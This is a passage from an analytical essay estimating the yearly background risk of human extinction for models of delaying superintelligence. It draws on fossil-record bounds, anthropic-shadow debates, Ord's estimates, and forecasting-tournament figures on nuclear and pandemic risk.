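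Their simulation uses a γ of 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from macroeconomics, and growth of 2% a year. The hazard rises by 2% a year for about the next 25 years and then declines, eventually by 0.4% a year. The chance of surviving forever, counted from today, is about 65%. They chose the date of the peak partly to make the chart clear, so it is not a forecast.

For delays of a few decades, this path matters mainly because the hazard rises first. If the background hazard starts at 0.1% and grows by 2% a year, the best wait in the 29-year example falls to about 24 years, and the later decline comes too late to change that. The decline does affect whether to launch at all. Under a constant hazard, any launch with some chance of success is better than never launching. But if the simulated path described a world without superintelligence, humanity would have a 65% chance of surviving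 if it never launched, and a launch whose risk stayed at 40% would be worse than that.

The model does not show whether delaying AI would raise or lower the background hazard. Since safety depends on wealth, a pause that slowed economic growth would postpone the decline in that hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that jumping ten years ahead today would raise the 65% by about 0.7 percentage points. But that jump advances all technology together, and they show that speeding up only some of it can have the opposite effect. In their counterexample, safety measures improve over time regardless of technology, and faster technological growth reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. Delaying AI alone while vaccines and other technologies keep improving would likewise change the pace of only some technology. The decline also depends on a planner who chooses the best policy, a standard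 real governments may struggle to meet.

### Individual deaths or extinction

The largest disagreement about the cost of waiting is over whether it includes ordinary deaths. Bostrom includes them, which puts the yearly hazard at 2.5%, at least 25 times a plausible extinction hazard. A death from heart disease then counts in full if the launch would have prevented it, and extinction counts as one more cause of death. Raising the death rate by 0.1 percentage points shortens Bostrom's 8-month wait by less than four months, but Binder's 29-year wait by 6.5 years.

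The 2.5% is also open to the empirical objection that it comes from present life expectancy, whereas the cost of waiting depends on death rates in a future where medicine keeps improving without superintelligence. In the discussion under Bostrom's forum post, one commenter complained that Bostrom explores such improvements as a special case but never estimates how likely they are. Another commenter agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that it has been slow so far and that treatments might be too expensive for most people. The same commenter added that a collapse of civilization, even one from which humanity recovered, could deprive people now alive of their chance to benefit from a launch, which is a reason to launch sooner.

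The idea that existing people gain from speed predates Bostrom's model. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to his 2014 book, mentions it in a single line. Commenters on the model objected that its ethical premise determined the result, and one wrote that the choice of ethical framework "trivially overdetermines the answer". Jan Kulveit argued that the model misrepresents even people now alive, because it counts their own years of life but leaves out other things they want. He said they also want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand.

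Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complicated ethics, or one faction in a "moral parliament", and that working out what each part implies separately is useful. On children, he answered that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He conceded that the wish for humanity to continue calls for the impersonal analysis, which he might never write. He also argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than all possible future people. His critic accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but pointed out that this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

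The critics are right that Bostrom's results depend mostly on the premise, and he largely grants this in his reply. His waiting times assume the premise, and they change a great deal if it is loosened. One reader proposed a test in which people give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and the launch is delayed as long as that sacrifice allows. With an initial risk of 20% and research that cuts the risk by 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to almost 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to 6.4%. With an initial risk of 50%, the wait grows from 9.4 years to nearly 20. The sacrifice is larger than it sounds, because 10% of life expectancy in the 20% case is about 112 years, nearly three times what the average person has left today.

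## What the fossil record says about natural extinction

Natural dangers are the only part of the background hazard that humanity has faced for its whole history. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bounds their combined risk using how long humanity has lasted. This method covers unknown dangers as well as known ones, because a species that has survived for 200,000 years has survived both. Adding up separate estimates of how likely asteroids, supervolcanoes and other known dangers are to kill everyone would leave out any danger that nobody has thought of.

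### A bound from survival time

Let μ be the yearly chance of natural extinction, and assume that it is the same every year. The chance of surviving T years is then

(1 − μ)^T

which is almost exactly exp(−μT) when μ is small. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 500 million, so the real rate is almost certainly lower. With a μ of 1 in 14,000 the chance would be about one in a million, and with 1 in 87,000 it would be about one in ten.

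Statisticians call this chance the likelihood of μ. Setting it equal to a chosen value L and solving for μ gives

μ = ln(1/L) / T

For a likelihood of one in ten, μ is ln 10 (2.303) divided by 200,000, which is 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000 per year. For one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8 and μ is 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000 per year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual natural risk is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost guaranteed to be below 1 in 14,000. A record ten times as long would make both bounds ten times lower.

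| Start of the record | Years survived | Bound at a likelihood of one in ten | Bound at a likelihood of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans (Moroccan fossil) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

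The figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, 1 in 870,000, comes from the last row and is the least reliable of the four. *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals all died out while the genus *Homo* survived, and anyone who traces human ancestry backwards will necessarily follow the branch that survived. The two-million-year record is therefore evidence about *Homo sapiens* only if our species faces the same extinction risk as the whole lineage.

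None of these figures is an estimate of the risk. The likelihood keeps rising as μ falls towards zero, so a rate of zero fits the record best. A rate of 1 in a million a year would give a 99.8% chance of surviving 2,000 years and an 82% chance of surviving 200,000. A rate of 1 in 100 million would give a 99.8% chance of surviving the full 200,000. We can't tell the two rates apart from one case of survival, so the record sets no lower limit on the risk.

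The probability that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000 also depends on what someone believed before looking at the fossils, so a likelihood of one in ten doesn't make that probability 10%. Someone who initially treated all values of μ as equally probable would get an average rate of 1 in 200,000 a year. Someone who instead gave equal weight to each power of ten between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 would get about 1 in 1.1 million. These averages differ by a factor of more than five, and both are well below the bound.

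The constant rate is a simplification, but if the hazard varied, the bound still applies to its average over the whole period. We can learn little about recent changes from such a long average. If the hazard had jumped to 1 in 1,000 a year a century ago, humanity would still have had a 90% chance of surviving that century. The bound therefore covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined since prehistory.

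### How fast other species die out

If the bound is correct, species similar to ours should die out at rates below it. Biologists measure these rates in extinctions per million species-years. A rate of 1 means a typical species has a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in a given year.

The highest fossil-based estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found is a median of 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per species each year. Another estimate, for mammals of the past 66 million years, is 0.4, or 1 in 2.5 million. Both are far below the bound of 1 in 87,000 from our own species. The higher estimate is slightly above the bound of 1 in 870,000 from our genus, so the mammal data support that bound less firmly.

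Biologists debate these background rates because they need them as a benchmark for the damage humans are doing to other species. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a benchmark of two extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or 2 per million species-years. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, argued that even the more common benchmark of 1 per million species-years is about ten times too high. Fossils are the direct evidence, but most come from hard-bodied sea animals, their dates are imprecise, and palaeontologists generally count genera rather than species.

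De Vos and colleagues therefore also used molecular phylogenies, which are family trees reconstructed from the DNA of living species. Extinct species are missing from these trees, but their loss affects the shape of the tree and the timing of its branches, so a statistical model can try to infer how many species went extinct. The median estimates of the extinction rate for various plants and animals ranged from 0.023 to 0.135. As a further check, the team looked at diversification, the rate at which species appear minus the rate at which they go extinct, which had medians of 0.05 to 0.2. They found no sign of a widespread decline in diversity before humans, and inferred that extinction had on average been slower than diversification. They settled on a typical extinction rate of about 0.1, or 1 in 10 million a year.

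Extinction rates estimated from evolutionary trees of living species alone are probably too low. In *Fossils improve extinction-rate estimates under state-dependent diversification models*, do Rosario Petrucci, May and Heath (2025) simulated the evolution of groups of species with known extinction rates, then estimated those rates from the results. Estimates from living species alone clustered near zero, and adding fossils brought them closer to the true rates. Bats are a real example. In *Reference genomes and fossils revise bat family phylogeny and biogeography*, Morales, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined DNA with evidence from 44 fossil species and estimated an extinction rate of 0.27 per million species-years, nine times an earlier figure.

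The published rates range from 0.023 to 2, a factor of almost 90. This spread matters a great deal to conservation biologists but has very little effect on a delay model, because even a rate of 2 gives a yearly risk of 1 in 500,000, less than a fifth of the 1-in-87,000 bound.

Hominins, the group made up of humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, are a smaller but more relevant sample. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a median lifespan of 620,000 years for hominin species, or 970,000 years after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. If the extinction risk is constant over time, these medians correspond to yearly risks of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million.

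van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, modelled the gaps in more detail and found that species typically appeared earlier and vanished later than their known fossils suggest. They estimate that *Homo erectus* lasted more than 2 million years. For the 16 extinct species in their analysis, the median lifespan comes to between 1.0 and 1.3 million years, depending on the model. These extinctions may not all have been natural, since *Homo sapiens* probably drove some of its relatives out of existence. Leaving those cases out would make the natural rate lower still.

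### Asteroids, eruptions and mass extinctions

The bound would also be in doubt if some natural event capable of killing everyone happened more often than the bound allows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected estimates of how often the main candidates occur.

| Event | Average interval in years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million |
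| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic km of material | 17,000 or 1.1 million, depending on the estimate |
| Flood basalt (a vast outpouring of lava) | 32 million |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million |
| Nearby gamma-ray burst | 170 million |
| Vacuum collapse (a change in empty space that destroys everything it reaches) | more than 1 billion |

Only the large eruptions come close to the bound. Their estimated rate of one every 17,000 years is five times the tighter bound of 1 in 87,000 per year, but slightly below the loosest bound of 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues incorrectly write that it exceeds even the loosest bound. If the estimate is right, either the tighter bound is wrong or most such eruptions don't threaten the whole species.

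The evidence suggests that the eruption of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra, did not nearly wipe out humans. The eruption, about 74,000 years ago, was the most severe of the past two million years. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) mentions a speculative hypothesis that it reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Later research found no severe volcanic winter in African climate records and showed that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Those climate records average over decades, so they could miss a short disaster. But most great apes show no population crash at that time, which would be surprising if the eruption had nearly wiped out humans.

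At a rate of one eruption every 17,000 years, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about 12. If each had carried a 17% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving all 12 would have been only about one in ten, so the average risk per eruption is probably lower than 17%.

Asteroids of about 1 km may also be too small to cause extinction. Impacts that throw up enough dust and sulphates to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once in 15 million years. Even if we pessimistically assume that every asteroid above 5 km, flood basalt, nearby supernova, gamma-ray burst and vacuum collapse would kill everyone, their combined rate is only about 1 in 4.7 million a year. That total excludes natural pandemics and unknown dangers, which the survival record covers.

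Mass extinctions offer a way to check estimates of natural extinction risk without listing the possible causes. There were five major ones in the past 541 million years, which is less than one per 100 million years. Adding 13 smaller ones raises the rate to one per 30 million years. The count depends partly on the definition, and *A Sixth Mass Extinction?* mentions a tally of up to 64 possible events. Even that would be one event in about 8.5 million years, and some of them might not have killed a species as widespread as ours.

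### The survivorship objection

All of this evidence comes from a planet where someone survived to collect it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. In their example, there is a 50% chance of a Toba-sized eruption in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Of all possible histories, 50% have no eruption, 5% have an eruption that humanity survives, and 45% have an eruption that kills everyone. Survivors will therefore find an eruption in their past in 5 cases out of 55, or about 9%, although the true chance was 5.5 times as high.

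The gap widens as the catastrophe becomes more deadly. Nobody finds evidence of an event that always kills everyone, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can give no confidence about how likely such events are. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that no one could observe. They say it affects hazards whose frequency researchers infer mainly from traces on Earth. Asteroids are a partial exception, because astronomers can now count those near Earth directly.

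Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this bias could distort their bound. They supposed that a new species must take some further step, such as developing language or science, before its members can study their past. They then worked out what can be inferred from a 200,000-year record, given that the step has happened. In the simplest version, the step is equally likely to happen every year, and the bounds changed by less than a factor of two however small they made that chance. The one-in-ten bound rose from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the one-in-a-million bound from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

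The bias stays small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would have done so quickly. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and developing science normally takes a million. The few species that develop it before going extinct will do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their history will be short, unlike humanity's.

This argument fails if the step takes a nearly fixed amount of time. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every species that developed it would have a record at least that long, however dangerous its world. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model with several steps in sequence, 16 steps are needed for 200,000 years to be a typical record at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000. The chance of completing all 16 within 10,000 years is then less than one in a trillion. They find this implausible because they doubt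 that anyone could be that sure science cannot develop early.

They also cite archaeological evidence that the timing was flexible. Modern behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. The evidence is suggestive at best, since early art doesn't show that science could have come early.

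### Whether survival counts as evidence

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the bound needs no correction. He agrees that survivors should expect to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but a long period without a fatal eruption is also evidence that eruptions are rare. He shows that these two effects cancel out, so over a long enough record the observed frequency is a good guide to the true rate.

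Thomas explains the cancellation with a coin and a dog. Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. Each time it lands heads, his dog may bark, but the dog never barks. If Jacob hadn't seen the results, the dog's silence would be evidence that there were few heads. Once he has counted the heads, the silence gives him no further evidence about the coin. In the same way, once geologists have counted the eruptions, the fact that none was fatal is no further evidence about how often eruptions happen.

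Jacob would still exist if the dog had barked, whereas nobody on Earth would exist after a fatal eruption. To argue that this difference doesn't matter, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's history and whose existence doesn't depend on it. She would take humanity's 200,000 years of survival as evidence that the hazard is low. A human historian has the same evidence, except that he also knows he is the human and not the Martian, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change the estimate.

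Applied to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, the objection is that they take it as given that humans became able to study their past, and then ask what the length of the record adds. Surviving long enough to reach that stage is already evidence of a low hazard, and their calculation leaves it out. With all the evidence included, the likelihood is

F(T) × exp(−μT)

where F(T) is the chance that a species which survives T years has become able to study its past by then. F(T) doesn't depend on μ, so it has no effect on the comparison between high and low hazards. The original bounds return unchanged, even if science always takes 200,000 years.

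Thomas is right that leaving out the evidence of survival needs a justification, but his answer relies on the principle, disputed among philosophers, that people should match their beliefs to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers exist. He developed this view in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021). A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, reaches the same conclusion from the self-indication assumption, under which one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Its analogy is a catastrophe that can permanently turn the sky from blue to green but never kills anyone. People who see a blue sky in that world would have ordinary evidence that such catastrophes are rare.

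*A Pin and a Balloon*, in contrast, accepts the anthropic shadow and estimates that accounting for it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases. It also warns that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so a small human action could set it off.

This disagreement matters little for a delay model. Even if the pessimistic total of 1 in 4.7 million a year were a hundred times higher, the risk would be 1 in 47,000 a year, or about 0.002%. If human survival carried no information, the ordinary extinctions of other mammals would still be evidence, because most of them had no bearing on whether humans would later exist. The shadow could seriously distort estimates only for events that sterilise the whole planet. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) derives a limit on the rate of such cosmic events from the ages of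 planets instead of from the Earth's survival. According to Thomas, this method gives an average of at least 2.5 billion years between events, compared with 4.5 billion if survival counts as evidence.

### Whether the old rate still applies

For most natural dangers, the hazard today is probably lower than in prehistory, because there are far more people, they live in almost every environment, and they can eat almost anything. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all those environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People can also study a threat and respond to it in ways their ancestors could not.

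Recent extinctions of other species show how much a wide geographic range can protect a species. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, counted 102 genera of plants and animals that had died out since 1500. Of these, 76% lived only on islands, although only about 20% of plant and animal species do. Humans caused these extinctions, so they are only indirect evidence about natural ones, but a small range leaves a species exposed to both kinds.

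Disease is the main reason to think that some natural risks have risen. An infection that would once have killed a single isolated band can now travel between continents in a day. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this, citing David Manheim's *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* (2018). They add that a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Dependence on power grids and long-distance food supplies could also make an eruption deadlier than it would have been for hunter-gatherers. But the prehistoric record doesn't include the benefits of vaccines, quarantine or stored food.

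The bound still limits reasonable estimates of these mixed dangers. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of extinction from a natural disease implies that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the bound from the genus holds. If modern conditions have more than doubled a risk, most of it comes from human circumstances. A modeller can therefore use the bound for the original risk and count the increase among the human-caused dangers.

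Ord's figures are consistent with such an increase. His two entries for natural dangers add up to about 1 in 500,000 a year, which is below the bound based on our species but above the one based on our genus.

Ord's estimates also cover disasters that permanently destroy civilization but leave some people alive. Prehistoric survival can't show how likely those are, because there was no civilization to lose. Applying the same formula to the roughly 10,000 years since agriculture began gives a much weaker bound of 1 in 4,300 (0.023%) a year. The frequency of eruptions suggests that the true risk is lower. Eruptions above 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about once every 17,000 years, so even if every one ended civilization for good, the risk from them would be 0.006% a year.

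In a delay model, λ can be no lower than the natural extinction rate. The fossil record shows that this rate is very low, but not exactly how low. At the upper bound of 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be about a hundredth of the 0.1% in Binder's example, and adding it would shorten his 29-year wait by little more than a month. Counting only natural extinction would make the recommended wait much longer, but it would mean assuming that humans pose no danger to themselves. Two hundred thousand years of human survival don't support that assumption, because for almost all of that time nobody could build a nuclear weapon or engineer a virus.

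## Estimates of the yearly risk from human causes other than advanced AI

Human-made dangers have no track record comparable to the 200,000 years that humanity has survived natural ones, so estimates of their risk come from individual scholars and surveys of forecasters. Most of these estimates cover about a century and include AI, which a delay model already counts in the transition risk. Before they can serve as a background hazard, AI's share has to be removed and the rest converted to a yearly rate.

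### Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, and the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10. To take AI out, divide the chances of survival. The chance of avoiding every catastrophe is 5/6, and the chance of avoiding one from AI is 9/10. If the dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all the others is

(5/6) / (9/10) = 0.926

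which leaves a risk of 7.4% for the century. The yearly rate is −ln(0.926) / 100, or 0.077%, about 1 in 1,300. Plain subtraction gives 6.7% and 0.069% a year. The sum of Ord's separate entries for the other dangers came to 8.7% and 0.09% a year, because his rounded entries add up to slightly more than 1 in 6. The choice between these methods hardly matters, since Ord meant his figures to show only "the right order of magnitude", as *Extinction of the human species* notes.

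Nearly 60% of Ord's non-AI hazard of 0.077% a year comes from two catch-all entries, one for unforeseen dangers and one for other human-caused dangers, so no study of wars or diseases could confirm or refute most of his figure. Engineered pandemics account for a bit over a third, and nuclear war and climate change contribute very little.

Ord reviewed the main risks in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, but gave no new numbers, saying that none had changed much. He thought climate risk had fallen. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range climate scientists had considered, and the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes the worst cases less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire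 in two years, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.

Ord found that some changes had lowered pandemic risk and others had raised it. Several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year, whereas the previous record for any vaccine was ten years. But governments spent little on defences against the next pandemic, risky research on pathogens continued, and AI was making biological knowledge easier to use. These revisions barely affect a delay model unless the pandemic revision is large. Raising Ord's estimate of nuclear risk tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, would increase his yearly rate only from 0.077% to 0.086%.

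The rate is higher in an older survey, in which Sandberg and Bostrom asked specialists in global catastrophic risk in 2008 how likely human extinction was before 2100. *Extinction of the human species* quotes their total as 19%, including 5% from superintelligent AI. Treating the risks as independent, removing AI leaves 14.7% over 92 years, or 0.17% a year. Much of the total came from technologies that didn't exist yet, so the estimate has the same weakness as Ord's catch-all entries.

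### A tournament of forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tried to get such numbers from many people under better conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years away. Participants made their own forecasts, then joined teams that wrote down the best arguments for high and low figures. They could revise their forecasts after reading others' views.

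The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, and it could never reward a correct forecast of extinction. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that for questions beyond 2030, participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and were scored on the accuracy of those predictions. The institute gave separate prizes for good written arguments. People with high scores tended to give lower estimates of every risk, which would be a reason to trust the lower estimates if people who are better at predicting opinions are also better at predicting catastrophes. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another.

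The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
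| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The expert medians for single causes come from specialists in that cause, and some of these groups were small. There were about 30 specialists for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and 7 for pathogens. The institute worried that open discussion might give someone dangerous ideas, so it asked about the worst pandemics only in surveys before and after the tournament, and half of its 14 biorisk experts didn't complete the second survey.

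The experts were not typical of their fields either. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one reader quoted the finding that about 42% of experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement much concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Another noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

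Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of argument, despite incentives to persuade.

The forecasters' record so far also doesn't show whose estimates of long-run risk to believe. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

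Forecasts of very small probabilities, such as a 0.01% risk of extinction, may also depend partly on the format of the question. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for extinction risks as odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered the answers by a factor of about a million. One of its employees expected a smaller effect among superforecasters and experts, because they are more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks, but nobody had tested this.

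### Taking AI out of the tournament totals

The same division that gave 0.077% for Ord works for the tournament, with 78 years between the forecasts and the end of 2100.

| Source and event | Total | AI | Everything else | Yearly rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 16.7% | 10% | 7.4% | 0.077% |
| Experts, extinction | 6% | 3% | 3.1% | 0.040% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 1% | 0.38% | 0.62% | 0.008% |
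| Experts, catastrophe | 20% | 12% | 9.1% | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 0.094% |

Subtracting the median estimate of AI risk from the median estimate of total risk does not necessarily give the median estimate of the risk from everything else. For example, suppose three forecasters put the total risk at 1%, 6% and 10%, and the part that comes from AI at 0%, 5% and 3%. The medians are 6% and 3%, which leaves 3% for everything else, but the forecasters' own figures for everything else are 1%, 1% and 7%, with a median of 1%. In the tournament, the experts' AI figure also comes from AI specialists alone, whereas their total comes from specialists in several fields. In addition, the institute asked about the total as a separate question, so a participant's total may not agree with their figures for single causes.

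Building the rate up from the individual causes instead shows how much this matters. The superforecasters' medians for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens add up to 0.084% by 2100. That is 0.0011% a year, about a seventh of the rate from subtraction. For the experts, the same sum gives 1.5%, or 0.020% a year, half the rate from subtraction. Some of the gap may come from dangers that the tournament didn't list, and some may be an artefact of using medians. The published medians don't show how much each contributes.

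An average over the century can also misstate the hazard during a delay. The superforecasters put total extinction risk at 0.01% by 2030, 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100. Subtracting their AI figures for the same dates leaves a yearly rate of about 0.001% up to 2030, 0.013% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.007% for the rest of the century. By these estimates, waiting a few years from 2022 would have added almost no extinction risk.

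In May and June 2026, the institute asked its regular panel of AI experts for the chance of a catastrophe, again the death of more than 10% of humanity, from any cause and from AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the report on this later survey, handles the AI share better because it calculates the share for each respondent before taking the median. If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert puts the total risk by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two thirds of it to AI. That leaves about 5% for other causes, or 0.07% a year.

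If AI progresses slowly, AI accounts for only about 30% of the total, and the median forecast for an AI catastrophe is 2%. These figures imply a total of just under 7% and a non-AI rate of about 0.06% a year, though the calculation mixes medians again. The slow scenario is closer to what a delay model needs, since its AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. But it doesn't cover later decades, so superintelligence could still arrive in time to affect the forecast for 2100.

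Some panelists doubted that subtracting the AI share makes sense, arguing that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as independent of AI. But respondents may well have counted a plague engineered with the help of today's AI as an AI catastrophe, although it is a background danger. Subtracting the whole AI share would then make the estimate of the background hazard too low.

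### Nuclear war

Forecasters have only a short history of nuclear weapons from which to estimate their risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that teams answering the tournament's nuclear questions couldn't agree on the base rate, the past frequency of relevant events. Most forecasters started from zero because no nuclear weapon has killed a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether they counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki separately. Some excluded those too because they considered the Second World War exceptional. One team found that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

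The absence of a catastrophe so far does not imply that the risk is zero. Some forecasters used the rule of three, which is the fossil-record bound with a likelihood of one in twenty. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, and dividing it by 77 years without a catastrophe gives an upper bound of 3.9% a year. The record is therefore compatible with a risk 75 times the 0.05% a year implied by the superforecasters' 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100.

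Near misses give forecasters more cases to count. Those who listed false alarms and crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and guessed how likely each had been to end in war tended to give higher estimates. Suppose there were ten such incidents in 80 years. If each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, the yearly risk was about 0.13%, and if each had a 10% chance, it was about 1.3%. Forecasters can take the list of incidents from the historical record, though some are probably still secret, but they have to guess the probabilities. One team admitted that adjusting for near misses was "going to end up being very subjective".

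A larger study by the institute and the Open Nuclear Network, published in October 2024, covered a less severe event, a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2045. According to the press release, *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the median expert gave it a 5% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. These convert to about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons*, written before the study came out, quotes a yearly risk of 0.092% from 117 experts and 43 superforecasters.

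The superforecasters' answers in the two studies don't fit together. In 2022 they gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, by 2050. That is 0.066% a year, higher than the 0.05% that superforecasters gave two years later for an event with a threshold of only 10 million deaths. The two groups were not identical, but any war that kills 800 million people also passes the lower threshold, so the second figure should have been higher unless the danger had fallen considerably between the studies. Ord thought it had risen. These medians could plausibly be off by a factor of two or three.

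### Engineered pandemics

The base rate is fairly informative for natural epidemics. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that most teams put the historical chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. If that rate continued, the chance by 2100 would be 20% to 24%. The superforecasters lowered this to 3.6% and the biorisk experts to 8.1%, mainly because of vaccines, antibiotics and better public health.

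Historical evidence on deliberate biological attacks is much scarcer. The best documented case that forecasters used was Japan's use of biological weapons against China during the Second World War, and no known biological attack has killed 100,000 people. Many participants doubted that states would want weapons that are hard to aim and expensive to develop when bombs and bullets are available. Others replied that the difficulty and expense would fall, and that a group wanting to kill everyone would not need to aim its weapons.

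The biorisk experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. Their median forecast was that no biological weapon would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050. Yet they gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 1% chance that one would cause extinction. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific ways a disaster could happen, or may have been thinking of routes the tournament didn't ask about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself. In that case the 1% would include some AI risk.

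More recent work estimates the risk of smaller and nearer events, where evidence can partly inform the estimates. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. This increase counts towards the background hazard.

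The forecasters later saw the results of a randomised trial that tested whether access to language models helped people with laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that most of them then slightly lowered their forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together, which had not happened during the tournament's four months of debate. They expected the chance of an outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from language models.

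Estimating extinction risk from these figures also requires an estimate of how often such events would lead to extinction. If human-caused epidemics with 100,000 deaths occur at 0.3% a year, Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for the century implies that about one in nine of them would become an existential catastrophe. The estimates from the tournament's biorisk experts imply that about one in 23 would end in extinction, and those from its superforecasters imply about one in 2,300. No outbreak or laboratory trial has provided evidence about which of these fractions is right.

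### From catastrophe to extinction

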